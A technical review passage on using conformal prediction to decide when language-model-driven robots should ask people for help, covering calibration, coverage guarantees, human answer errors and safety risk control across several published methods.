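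Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.7 to one drawer and 0.3 to the other, and the threshold is 0.2. Both drawers are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, giving about 0.84 and 0.16. The second drawer now falls below the threshold, so the robot acts without asking, even though the planner has the same information and ranks the drawers in the same order.

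Doula and Mühlhäuser measured this effect with three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. The models answered at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, using thresholds calibrated at each of the other settings. On the hard multiple-choice questions, average coverage fell from 90.2 to 63.9 percent, and to 50.8 percent with the worst calibration setting. On easier common-sense questions, it fell from 91.2 to 82.7 percent.

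None of the four data sets consisted of robot tasks. The one closest to planning, in which the model chooses a function for a phone to carry out, showed average coverage losses of only a few points. Under the worst calibration setting, coverage on that data set still fell below the target for six of the eight models. The size of the loss varied between models and data sets with no simple pattern, and some changes raised coverage, so a developer can't predict the effect from the change alone.

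One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting the robot might use and keep the lowest confidence threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all the tests but made the prediction sets larger. If the developer controls the settings, recalibrating after each change is simpler. When a change affects only the scores, the old labels still apply, so recalibrating takes computer time but no new labelling. A developer who rents a model may not know when something has changed, but could check cheaply by rerunning a few hundred stored calibration scenarios every week and comparing the scores.

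### Results with newer models

Derner tested a conformal rule in November 2026 with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. Only Gemma without reasoning returned usable token probabilities, so KnowNo's original scoring could be used in only one of the six set-ups. Derner instead asked each model ten times whether an instruction was clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and built the rule's prediction set from the answers.

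Derner calibrated the threshold on 432 household instructions, then kept it fixed for 441 other household instructions, 181 for a factory cell and a delivery robot, and 198 navigation commands written by other researchers. The results are average penalties, not coverage. The penalty is 1 for a needless question about a clear instruction, 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one.

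With the conformal rule, the average penalty was 0.40 per household instruction, 0.05 in the two new robot settings and 0.11 on the navigation commands. Always asking for help would have given penalties of about 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. Robots using the rule also carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. The old threshold therefore remained useful in new settings, although the guarantee no longer applied. The lower penalty in the new settings doesn't mean that the shift helped, because the new scenes listed every object, while the household scenes listed only those in view.

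These figures can't show whether coverage met a target, and a precise target would be hard to reach anyway because the ten votes usually agree. On the calibration instructions, they all agreed in 74 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model. Suppose the votes always agree and are right 90 percent of the time. For any target safely below 90 percent, the threshold is 1 and every set contains one label, so the robot never asks for help and is right 90 percent of the time. For any target above 90 percent, the threshold drops to 0 and every set contains all four labels, so the robot always asks.

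## Failures of sight and movement

A user who asks for 85 percent success presumably wants the robot to complete 85 percent of its tasks, not just plan that many correctly. In the office kitchen, 87 percent of KnowNo's plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks. Ren and colleagues report that about 86 percent of the robot's movements worked. Since 86 percent of 87 percent is about 75 percent, failed movements account for nearly all of the gap.

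Asking more questions would not have closed the gap. If 86 percent of movements succeed, the robot must choose the right action 98.8 percent of the time to complete 85 percent of its tasks, which would require asking for help far more often than it did. It could not reach a 90 percent target even if every plan were perfect.

Movements failed less often in the food-sorting trial, only once in KnowNo's 50 tasks, but the set-up helped. The arm picked things up by suction, and Ren and colleagues put clear tape on the donut, the waffle and some other toys to make them smooth enough to grip. In the kitchen, a learned controller produced most of the movements directly from camera images. For some harder tasks, the researchers supplied the objects' positions and scripted the motion. These tasks included the method's best-known example, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, so the robot never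 had to find the bowl.

Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their guarantee is that it assumes the robot's movements work and the description of the objects is correct.

### A wrong name in the description

The object detector in the food-sorting trial had trouble distinguishing the peanut butter from the meat patty because both are dark. Ren and colleagues changed the scenarios so that the two never appeared together.

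Suppose the detector had reported the meat patty as peanut butter. The prompt lists peanut butter among the foods the person likes, so the planner would confidently choose the blue plate, although the person dislikes meat patties. Asking the person might not help. If the robot asked "Do you like peanut butter?", the person would truthfully answer yes, and the patty would still go on the wrong plate.

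Conformal prediction can allow for such mistakes if they also occur in the calibration set. This requires using the real detector to generate the calibration descriptions, and the person labelling them has to look at the table as well as the text. If the detector then misleads the planner in 5 percent of scenarios, those cases use up a third of the errors that an 85 percent target allows, so the threshold falls and the robot asks more questions. Someone who labels from the text alone would mark the blue plate as correct, and the detector's mistake would not affect the threshold.

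A developer could also calibrate the detector and the planner separately. The detector would give each object a set of possible names, such as "peanut butter" and "meat patty", and the planner would form a prediction set for every possible description of the scene. The robot would act without asking only if all of these sets contained the same single action. If the right description is among the candidates in 95 percent of scenes, and the planner's set for a right description contains the correct action 90 percent of the time, then at least one of the two fails at most 15 percent of the time, which meets the 85 percent target.

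Calibrating the detector and the planner separately shows which one the doubt comes from. If the robot is unsure only what an object is, it can move its camera closer instead of interrupting someone. However, this takes more computation, since three objects with two possible names each give eight descriptions to plan for. Adding the two error rates also overstates the overall error rate when the detector and the planner tend to fail in the same scenes.

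### Choosing the object from the image

The method in *Surrogate Uncertainty* scores the objects in the image directly, so it needs no written description. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up disinfectant when someone asks for hairspray. Their software estimates the probability that the person meant each object, based on how the vision-language model performed on similar labelled cases.

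The software compares each past case with the new request in three ways: by the wording, by how the words relate to the image, and by the image alone. Each comparison gives a distance d, and the case counts with weight

w = exp(−10 d_text) × exp(−10 d_cross) × exp(−10 d_image)

A case at distance 0.1 on all three measures has a weight of about 0.05, so twenty such cases count as much as one exact match. The software uses the weighted cases to estimate how often the model's choices were right. The estimate can be uncertain because there are few similar cases, or because there are many and the model often got them wrong. More labelled data would help with the first problem, but the second is a weakness of the model itself.

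Conformal prediction then sets a threshold meant to keep the intended object in the prediction set at the chosen rate, for at least 90 percent of possible calibration sets. Besides the doubt about using the same labelled cases twice, this guarantee depends on a separate detector that first outlines the candidate objects. If the detector misses the intended object, no threshold can add it to the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues assume that this rarely happens.

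The version that judges each object separately gives a weaker guarantee than a user might think. If a table holds seven objects and the robot judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it will make at least one mistake on about 30 percent of such tables.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probability estimates on a Fetch robot, which has one arm and a camera in its head. They ran 70 trials for each method, using ten tabletops with seven objects each. The objects were scattered on half of the tabletops and stacked on the other half. The robot received instructions such as "pick all medical objects" and could ask a question, check an object with the person, pick it up, or move it out of the way.

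| Controller | Wrong object for the instruction | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 with the same detection and grasping software as the methods below | 28 | 3 |
| Estimates with a simple cut-off, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 |
| Estimates with a simple cut-off, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimates with a planner that looks ahead | 8 | 2 |

Better detection software alone did not help GPT-5.1, which usually failed by committing to an object too soon. The two versions with a simple cut-off differed only in which model wrote the questions, yet one made nine of these errors and the other made two. The wording of a question may therefore matter a good deal, and a guarantee about prediction sets doesn't account for it.

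None of these versions used the conformal threshold, so the trial supports the estimates but doesn't test the guarantee. The guarantee could hardly have applied anyway, because the labelled cases came from public image collections rather than the robot's own table. Such a mismatch can eliminate the method's benefit. Molmo gained more than 11 points on one part of RefCOCO when the labelled cases came from the same collection. When they came from RoboRefIt, a collection made for robots, it scored 69.3, slightly below the 69.5 it scored without the method.

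### Predicting what each motion would do

Yuan and colleagues' *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* starts from motions the robot can make, whereas KnowNo starts from sentences. A controller trained on about a hundred demonstrations proposes ten motions. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show, predicts the result of each one. A vision-language model then describes each result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole."

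The software merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as an option. Another model scores the options against the instruction. Calibration uses whole tasks, as in KnowNo. If only "none of the above" reaches the threshold, the robot asks the person to take over the controls.

Models asked directly for these scores tend to pick a motion even when none is suitable. Yuan and colleagues therefore separate what the person wants from what the robot can do:

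P(option | results, instruction) = Σ P(option | results, intent) × P(intent | instruction)

The sum runs over the intents that the model rates as possible. Suppose a person says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten motions put it in the right-hand hole. The model might give a probability of 0.8 that the person is right-handed and 0.2 that they are left-handed. If they are left-handed, no motion is suitable, so "none of the above" scores 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, both options enter the set and the robot asks which hole to use. If the person chooses the left one, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for help with the movement.

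The robot often needed this second kind of help. For 10 of the 40 clear instructions in the real-robot calibration data, none of the ten motions put the object where the person wanted it.

The set is guaranteed to contain every correct option at the target rate only if the predicted results and their descriptions are right. "None of the above" can be the correct option, so asking a person to take over can count as a success. The target rate therefore doesn't apply to the share of tasks the robot completes itself.

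In the main real-robot test, the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins. In a second test, run in simulation, it had to place a square nut on a peg. The target was 85 percent in both. Each row below covers 20 trials, so one trial equals five percentage points. "Uncalibrated" is an earlier system that also predicts the results of motions but has no conformal threshold.

| Test and method | Completed the task | Rightly asked for help | Acted wrongly | Asked needlessly |
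|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear instructions, uncalibrated | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cup, clear instructions, calibrated | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Cup, clear instructions, after learning | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cup, vague instructions, uncalibrated | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Cup, vague instructions, calibrated | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Cup, vague instructions, after learning | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
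| Nut, clear instructions, after learning | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Nut, vague instructions, after learning | 65% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The calibrated method helped most with vague instructions about the cup, where it cut wrong actions from 40 to 10 percent. Across both kinds of instruction, 90 percent of trials ended in a completed task or a correct request for help, which was above the target.

"After learning" means after the robot had been trained on the person's corrections. Whenever the person took over, the software recorded how their movements differed from the controller's, and a small network learned to make similar adjustments. Yuan and colleagues then recalibrated, because the adjusted controller proposes different motions. The robot completed 34 of the 40 cup tasks, up from 30, but it acted wrongly in six, up from three, and no longer asked the person to take over. These numbers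 are too small to show that learning made the robot overconfident, though a developer should check for it.

Yuan and colleagues take the 85 percent completion rate for the cup as support for their theorem, but the support is fairly weak because the cup test drew its instructions from the same list as the calibration set, and only the proposed motions were new. In the simulated test, which used instructions that were not in the calibration set, the robot completed 67.5 percent of the tasks after learning, or 82.5 percent including correct requests for help. With 40 trials, the difference between 82.5 and 85 percent could be due to chance.

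The method did save human effort. With the cup, the person controlled the robot for 6 percent of the steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will. A robot that asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed needed it for 16 percent of the steps. These figures count a spoken question as one step, which understates the new method's burden if people mind being interrupted.

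The threshold doesn't protect against errors in the world model. If the predicted images show the block sliding into the hole but the real block jams, the robot will act without asking for help and fail. Yuan and colleagues attribute their lower success in simulation and with block insertion to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. Including such errors in the calibration would require carrying out each proposed motion and labeling what happened. With 80 scenarios, ten motions and two stages per task, that is 1,600 motions.

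### Calibrating on complete runs

An alternative is to let the whole robot attempt the task and count how often it fails. Liu and colleagues do this for vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movement. They describe earlier work on these models as handling uncertainty one action at a time. ReconVLA, for example, compares several possible actions and carries out the least uncertain one. But it is hard to predict whether a task will succeed from the error in one action, because an error of a centimetre matters when the gripper closes on a cup but hardly matters while the arm is crossing the table.

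Their system, R2-VLA, looks up recorded demonstrations that resemble the current scene and gives them to the model as examples. The predictor that decides when to ask is a small added network, trained to estimate this distance between the model's next action and an expert's:

u = √( (1/HD) × Σ ((â − a) / σ)² )

Here â is the model's action and a is the expert's. The sum runs over H consecutive movements, each described by D numbers for position, rotation and grip, and σ is the usual spread of each number. During use, the robot carries out the model's action if the estimated distance is at most λ, and the expert's action otherwise.

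Raising λ lets the robot act with less certainty, but it doesn't always reduce the number of requests. A poor action may take the robot into an unfamiliar position where it has to ask repeatedly. Liu and colleagues therefore choose ten values of λ and run 200 complete tasks with each. If F of the 200 runs fail, they calculate

p = P(B ≤ F), where B ~ Binomial(200, ε)

The p-value p is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε, the highest rate the user allows. They keep a value of λ only if p is at most 0.005, which is 5 percent divided by the ten values tested. Of the values they keep, they choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

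With 95 percent confidence, the chosen λ keeps the failure rate on whole tasks at or below ε. A run counts as a failure whatever went wrong, so the guarantee covers mistakes of sight, planning and movement. It holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration runs and the expert is as good and as available as in those runs.

For a target of 80 percent, a value of λ passes the test only if at most 25 of its 200 runs fail, a success rate of at least 87.5 percent.

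Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA in simulation with three models and four groups of tasks. It met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other. To measure the effect of timing, they also had the expert act equally often but at random steps. With the model π₀-FAST, average success was 62.8 percent without help, 65.5 percent with help at random steps and 72.0 percent with R2-VLA, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

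The success rates are surprisingly close to the targets, given how strict the test is. With π₀-FAST and a target of 80 percent, they were between 78.9 and 83.2 percent, although every accepted λ should have succeeded in at least 87.5 percent of its calibration runs. The mismatch is larger in a version calibrated with only 50 runs, where a value of λ passes if no more than two runs fail. In that version, the robot succeeded 79 percent of the time on one group of tasks. A robot with that true success rate would fail no more than twice in about one of every 1,300 sets of 50 runs. Even with ten values of λ to try, this should happen in fewer than one in a hundred calibrations.

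The published rates suggest that either the calibration runs were easier than the test runs or the software accepted values of λ that the published rule would reject. This inference is not based on the code. In either case, the 95 percent confidence would not apply to the tested robots, even though they mostly met their targets.

### What complete runs cost

Testing ten values of λ with 200 runs each requires 2,000 runs for one group of tasks. In simulation this takes only computer time. On a real robot, at two minutes per run including resetting the scene, it would take about 67 hours, with an expert present throughout. By comparison, Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step scenarios in an hour and a half.

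R2-VLA also adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations, which changes how the robot behaves. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the calibration with new runs after every update. The robot succeeded more often and asked for help less as it stored more corrections, but on a real robot each recalibration could take another 67 hours.

Using fewer runs makes the robot ask for help more often. With 50 runs per value of λ instead of 400, π₀-FAST needed the expert's action for 55.1 percent of steps instead of 45.9 percent, at about the same success rate. A developer could save time by testing values of λ in a fixed order, from most cautious to boldest, and stopping at the first that fails, so the boldest may never need testing. Because the order is set in advance, each test can use the full 5 percent chance of error. With a target of 80 percent success, a value can then pass with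 up to 30 failures in 200 runs instead of 25.

Helping R2-VLA is also more demanding than helping KnowNo, because the expert has to supply the movement instead of picking from a list. In the main tests, the expert acted for 21 percent of steps on average with the smallest model, 33 percent with the largest and 49 percent with π₀-FAST. This expert was another trained program, which always responded immediately. A person would have to take over and hand back control many times during a single task, and might reasonably prefer to do the whole task if needed for 49 percent of the steps.

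Even this much help didn't make the robot reliable. Liu and colleagues mostly set each model's target success rate at least five percentage points above what it achieved alone. On the longest tasks, π₀-FAST had a target of only 40 percent and succeeded 42.7 percent of the time, with the expert acting for two thirds of the steps. Asking more often is unlikely to raise success much above the expert's own rate, so a user who wants 95 percent needs an expert who succeeds at least that often.

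A count of failed runs also doesn't show a developer whether to improve the camera, the planner or the arm. For a robot like KnowNo's, it may be more practical to calibrate the planner on labelled scenarios, then test the complete robot once with the threshold fixed. The test takes 200 runs, or about seven hours at two minutes each. If the kitchen robot completed 76 percent of them, its developer could tell users with 95 percent confidence that it completes at least 70 percent of such tasks. This figure is lower than 85 percent, but it covers the robot's actions as well as its plans.

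## Rare cases, human answers and harm

An 85 percent success target doesn't specify which tasks may fail, even when the camera, the planner and the arm all work as they did in calibration. Suppose 80 percent of a household's requests are clear and the planner always gets them right. The other 20 percent have two equally likely readings, such as the top drawer or the middle one. A robot that guesses at every ambiguous request instead of asking gets half of them right, so it succeeds in 90 percent of all tasks and meets the target.

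Calibration doesn't always prevent this. The planner in the earlier example always gives the top drawer 0.9 and the middle one 0.1, so the robot never asks. If the planner gave each drawer 0.5 instead, the robot would ask, because the threshold would have to admit scores of 0.5 to avoid excluding 20 percent of the correct actions. The guarantee holds for both planners, but a person who always wants the middle drawer would always get it with the second planner and never with the first.

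KnowNo did the same when it chose the top drawer for the soda without asking. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, spatially vague requests were one of seven equally common types. Guessing on all of them would lower the success rate by about 7 percentage points, less than half of what the target allows.

The average also doesn't show how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the main safety test of *Introspective Planning*, KnowNo had an overstep rate of 35.3 percent, which means that about one in three of the actions it took without asking was wrong or unjustified.

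The difference between clear and ambiguous requests was much smaller in that paper. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded in 90.5 percent of clear tasks and 84.5 percent of ambiguous ones, largely because it asked for help with most of the ambiguous ones. An average success rate can therefore hide poor performance on one group of requests, but it doesn't always.

### A threshold for each kind of request

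One response is to calibrate each group of tasks separately. The developer computes a threshold from each group's calibration scenarios and applies it to new requests in that group. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group. In the drawer example, the correct action scores 0.1 in half of the vague scenarios, so the threshold for that group drops to 0.1 and the robot asks, while the threshold for clear requests stays high.

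The robot has to recognise a request's group before it knows what the person wants. It can group requests by things it observes, such as whether the request involves an appliance or whether several objects match the noun. It can't use "ambiguous requests" as a group without a reliable way to detect ambiguity, which is the original problem.

Groups can also be defined by the correct answer. The developer could give all options that mention the middle drawer their own threshold, based on the calibration scenarios in which the middle drawer was correct. An option enters the set if it reaches the threshold for its group. The people who want the middle drawer then have their own 85 percent guarantee, although the robot doesn't know in advance who they are.

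Each group needs its own data. As Feldman and colleagues note, a developer with N cases can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(N + 1), and a group with few cases also needs a wide safety margin. If a developer divides 400 kitchen scenarios equally among seven types, each has about 57. To be 99 percent sure of 85 percent coverage in one group, the developer has to use the 55th of that group's 57 scores, which gives about 95 percent coverage on average. The average was 89 percent with all 400 scenarios together, so the robot would now ask more questions about every type. Keeping the smaller margin would take 400 scenarios for each type, or 2,800 in total, which is about ten and a half hours of labelling at the pace Ren and colleagues report.

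Rare cases are easier to study when each group of scenarios has its own threshold. If appliances have a separate threshold, the developer can add as many microwave scenarios to the calibration set as needed without changing how the robot treats other requests, as would happen with a single threshold. The developer can also choose a stricter target for appliances. A 99 percent target, with 99 percent confidence in the calibration, requires at least 459 appliance scenarios.

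### Why no method covers every single case

A guarantee of 85 percent coverage for each individual scenario would be better still, but Vovk showed in 2012 that no method can usefully provide one without further assumptions.

Suppose a method guarantees that, for every scene and request, its set of options includes the right answer at least 85 percent of the time, whatever the true pattern of right answers is. If a scene and request are so specific that they never occur in the calibration set, the calibration data look the same whether the right answer is the sponge or the bowl, so the method produces its set in the same way in both cases. To meet the guarantee in both, it must include the sponge and the bowl at least 85 percent of the time each, and the same applies to every other option.

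With five options, the sets would contain at least 4.25 options on average. The robot could act alone at most 19 percent of the time, and its choice then would not depend on the request.

The argument doesn't apply to a request that recurs in the same words and the same scene, because that request can form its own group. A developer can also assume that similar scenarios have similar answers, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that assumption is.

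### When the person gives the wrong answer

The proof assumes that people always answer correctly. If h is the share of tasks in which the robot asks one question and a is the share of answers that are wrong, the guarantee weakens to

success ≥ 1 − ε − h × a

In the office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of scenarios. If 5 percent of the human answers had been wrong, about 3.4 percent of scenarios would have had a wrong answer. Some of these would have failed anyway because the right action was missing from the prediction set. Plan success would have dropped from 87 percent to about 84 percent, just below the 85 percent target.

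The loss is larger when a task involves several questions. In the food-sorting trial, the robot asked roughly 174 questions per 100 tasks. The same error rate could have lowered plan success by up to 8.7 percentage points, from 76 percent to about 67 percent, below the target of 75 percent.

A higher target helps only up to a point. A robot that asks about everything can succeed at most 95 percent of the time here, because that is how often the person answers correctly. If the planner would be right 97 percent of the time on a clear request, asking about it makes a mistake more likely. Needless questions can therefore lower the success rate as well as annoy people.

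Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. A developer could account for it by having real people answer the robot's questions during calibration and counting the outcomes, but this takes far more of people's time than labelling does.

### How people choose from a set

People may answer a question like "Which drawer?" wrongly less than 5 percent of the time, and harder questions far more often. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 450 paid participants labelled photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or names in sentences. Some worked without help, some saw the model's top three labels, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers told people how often the sets contained the right label, but not which labels the model rated more likely.

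People were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with three fixed suggestions in all three tasks. But they did not always choose the right answer when the set contained it. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right label 91.8 percent of the time, but people were right only 59.1 percent of the time, so they chose the right label at most 64 percent of the time when it was in the set. The model would have done better alone on this task, since its first choice was right 67.2 percent of the time.

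When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and people's accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. People were about as accurate as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets contained a single label. A weak planner with a conformal guarantee would have a similar problem, since it keeps its coverage by giving people longer lists.

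These participants were judging what a stranger felt, but the owner of a robot usually knows which drawer they meant. The trial's results apply better to questions that require knowledge the person may lack. For example, if a robot asks whether to microwave the melamine plate or the ceramic one, the person may not know that melamine is a poor choice.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible. The paper distinguishes people who use a set to check a judgement they have already made from people who choose only from the set. Choosing only from the set is risky with a robot, because the proof holds only if the person stops the robot when the right action is missing. Someone who assumes the set is complete may pick the least bad option instead.

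### Questions that are easier to answer

KnowNo's rule decides when to ask, but a person's answer also depends on the question. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose one visible attribute to ask about, such as colour, printed text or size. They pick the attribute a whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the set C of candidate objects:

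IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice among four equally likely cups has an entropy of 2 bits. If two are red, one is blue and one is green, asking about colour narrows the choice to two cups half the time and to one cup otherwise. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits. If all four are ceramic, asking about the material gains nothing.

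When two attributes tie, the software uses the one that people remember better. The ranking comes from a survey of 1,200 people, in which text and colour usually came first and size came last. For a shelf of books, the method produced the question "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" When Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, wrote its own question, it mentioned one book by title and then asked which to bring.

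In an online test, the new questions led to the right object 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for the model's free-form questions and 73.7 percent when the model had to choose a single attribute itself. People also ranked the new questions easiest to answer.

Not all the failures are human errors, because Gemini had to interpret each answer and could misread it. If these failure rates applied to a robot that asks for help in 67 percent of tasks, its success rate would fall by 7.7 percentage points with the better questions, instead of 13.8.

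The test was also fairly favourable to the method. It allowed one question per scene, assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly, and used scenes in which one well-chosen attribute was enough. Terashima and colleagues credit both parts of their method, but they didn't test it without the memory ranking, so most of the benefit could come from choosing an informative attribute.

### A spill and a fire

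KnowNo's calibration counts spilling water and starting a fire as one failure each. Suppose one robot spills something in 150 of 1,000 tasks, and another spills something in 149 and starts a fire in one. Both meet an 85 percent target exactly. If a fire is as bad as 1,000 spills, the second robot does more than seven times as much harm as the first.

*Introspective Planning* includes a test with only safety-critical scenarios, such as choosing a bowl for the microwave. KnowNo succeeded in 83 percent of them, close to its target, but 64 percent of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option. The robot asked for help in 78 percent of the scenarios. Even if the sets in the other 22 percent all contained an unsafe option, the robot must have offered a person an unsafe option in at least 42 percent of scenarios.

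In the broader safety test with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo chose an unsafe action without asking for help in only 1 percent of scenarios, compared with 2.5 to 4 percent for methods using ordinary prompting without calibration. Human answers may pose the greater danger. If people picked the unsafe option 5 percent of the time when the robot offered one, about 2 percent of the safety-critical tasks would end in an unsafe action that a person had approved.

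The direct version of introspective planning included unsafe options in only 6 percent of its sets and succeeded in 93 percent of the same scenarios. It has no calibrated guarantee, but it clearly performed better on these tasks.

### Limiting mistakes and questions together

In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) let the user limit both how often the correct action is missing from the set and how often the robot asks for help. Their system, RCIP, scores the person's possible intents and finds the best action for each likely one. It asks only if those actions differ. For example, a robot sorting a carrot doesn't need to ask whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", because the carrot goes in that bin either way.

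For calibration, the software tries many combinations of threshold and temperature on 400 scenarios. It keeps a combination only if a statistical test supports both limits. KnowNo adjusts only the threshold.

In one simulated test, two cars had to pass through a room with five narrow hallways, and the robot car didn't know which one the other driver had chosen. With a target success rate of 85 percent, RCIP succeeded in 86 percent of runs and asked for help in 27 percent. KnowNo succeeded in 87 percent and asked in 58 percent. Without help, the robot succeeded in 59 percent, so RCIP asked about once for each additional success and KnowNo about twice.

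Sometimes no combination can satisfy both limits, which is useful to know before the robot enters the home. If half of all requests are equally likely to have either of two meanings, a robot with a target success rate of 85 percent has to ask in at least 20 percent of tasks. A user who allows questions in only 10 percent of tasks will then have no valid setting.

The limit on questions is also weaker for tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can lead to situations that calibration didn't cover. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the two error rates. With 15 percent for missing actions and 30 percent for questions, they can guarantee only that the robot asks in at most 45 percent of tasks.

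RCIP still assumes that asking always leads to the right action. The hallway test also counts every wrong action equally. A developer could add a third limit to the same procedure, on unsafe actions, but would need enough scenarios to estimate how often unsafe actions occur.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

*Conformal risk control* limits an average loss instead of a failure rate, so a fire can count for more than a spill. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss in calibration scenario i when the robot uses setting λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The developer picks the least cautious setting for which

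(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the average loss that the user accepts. If every failure has a loss of 1, this is the rule that SCP-NL2TL used to limit wrong formulas.

Because of the term B, ruling out rare disasters takes many scenarios. If a spill has a loss of 1 and a fire a loss of 1,000, and the user accepts an average loss of 0.15 per task, the developer needs at least 6,666 scenarios, even if none of them involves any harm. A few hundred harmless scenarios can't show that fires are rare enough. With 400, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is an average loss equal to about 2.5 spills per task, which is too high to be useful.

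The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Larger prediction sets meet this requirement if people always answer correctly. If people sometimes choose badly, a larger set may increase the risk of fire by adding the metal bowl to a list that had only the plastic one.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to robots moving near pedestrians, without a language model. The robot predicts how people will walk, and conformal risk control sets an extra safety margin to allow for prediction errors. A small network adjusts the margin as the situation changes.

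In simulated crowds, this reduced the share of runs with a collision to 3.0 percent, from 38.8 percent with a standard safety filter that ignored the uncertainty. The robot also reached its goal less often, in 84.8 percent of runs compared with 96.4 percent for the standard filter. With a fixed margin, the robot collided in 10.2 percent of runs and reached its goal in only 31.6 percent.

The robot still broke its safety constraint, which includes keeping a metre away from people, at a rate of 53.2 percent. The guarantee applies to one time step, not to a whole run. In a simpler test with one pedestrian, each run had 80 steps of a tenth of a second. If every step carried an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, 55 percent of such runs would have at least one. Gonzales and colleagues measured 15 percent, so the errors probably cluster in a few runs, but a small risk per step can still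 add up to a much larger risk over a run.

### A separate safety check

A developer can also keep the planner's guarantee unchanged and add a warning system that has its own guarantee. In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at that moment. Later, it gives a warning whenever the current state is close enough to the stored states and far enough from those from safe runs.

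Because the calibration uses only unsafe cases, the guarantee applies to the group that matters. Among runs that would become unsafe, the system misses at most a share ε. If β is the share of all runs that become unsafe, then

P(unsafe without a warning) ≤ ε × β

In one simulation, a drone had to fly around obstacles that its controller had no information about, and it crashed in 52 percent of the original flights. With 25 unsafe examples and ε = 0.2, the bound is about 10 percent. The drone had no collisions in 50 test flights, though it often had to respond to a warning.

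The main drawback is false alarms, which become more common as ε gets smaller. The system also needs examples of the harm it's meant to prevent. A drone that crashes every other flight produces 25 examples in about 50 flights, but a robot that does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks would need about 25,000 tasks to produce as many. To miss at most 1 percent of unsafe runs, the system needs at least 99 unsafe examples. Simulation makes it practical to collect enough examples when the simulated accidents resemble real ones.

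For a household planner, a similar check could remove unsafe options before the robot shows anyone the list. The developer should add it before calibration, so that the threshold accounts for correct actions the check wrongly removes. If a check added after calibration removed the correct action in 2 percent of scenarios, it would lower the actual success rate by up to two percentage points, but the rate promised to the user would stay the same.
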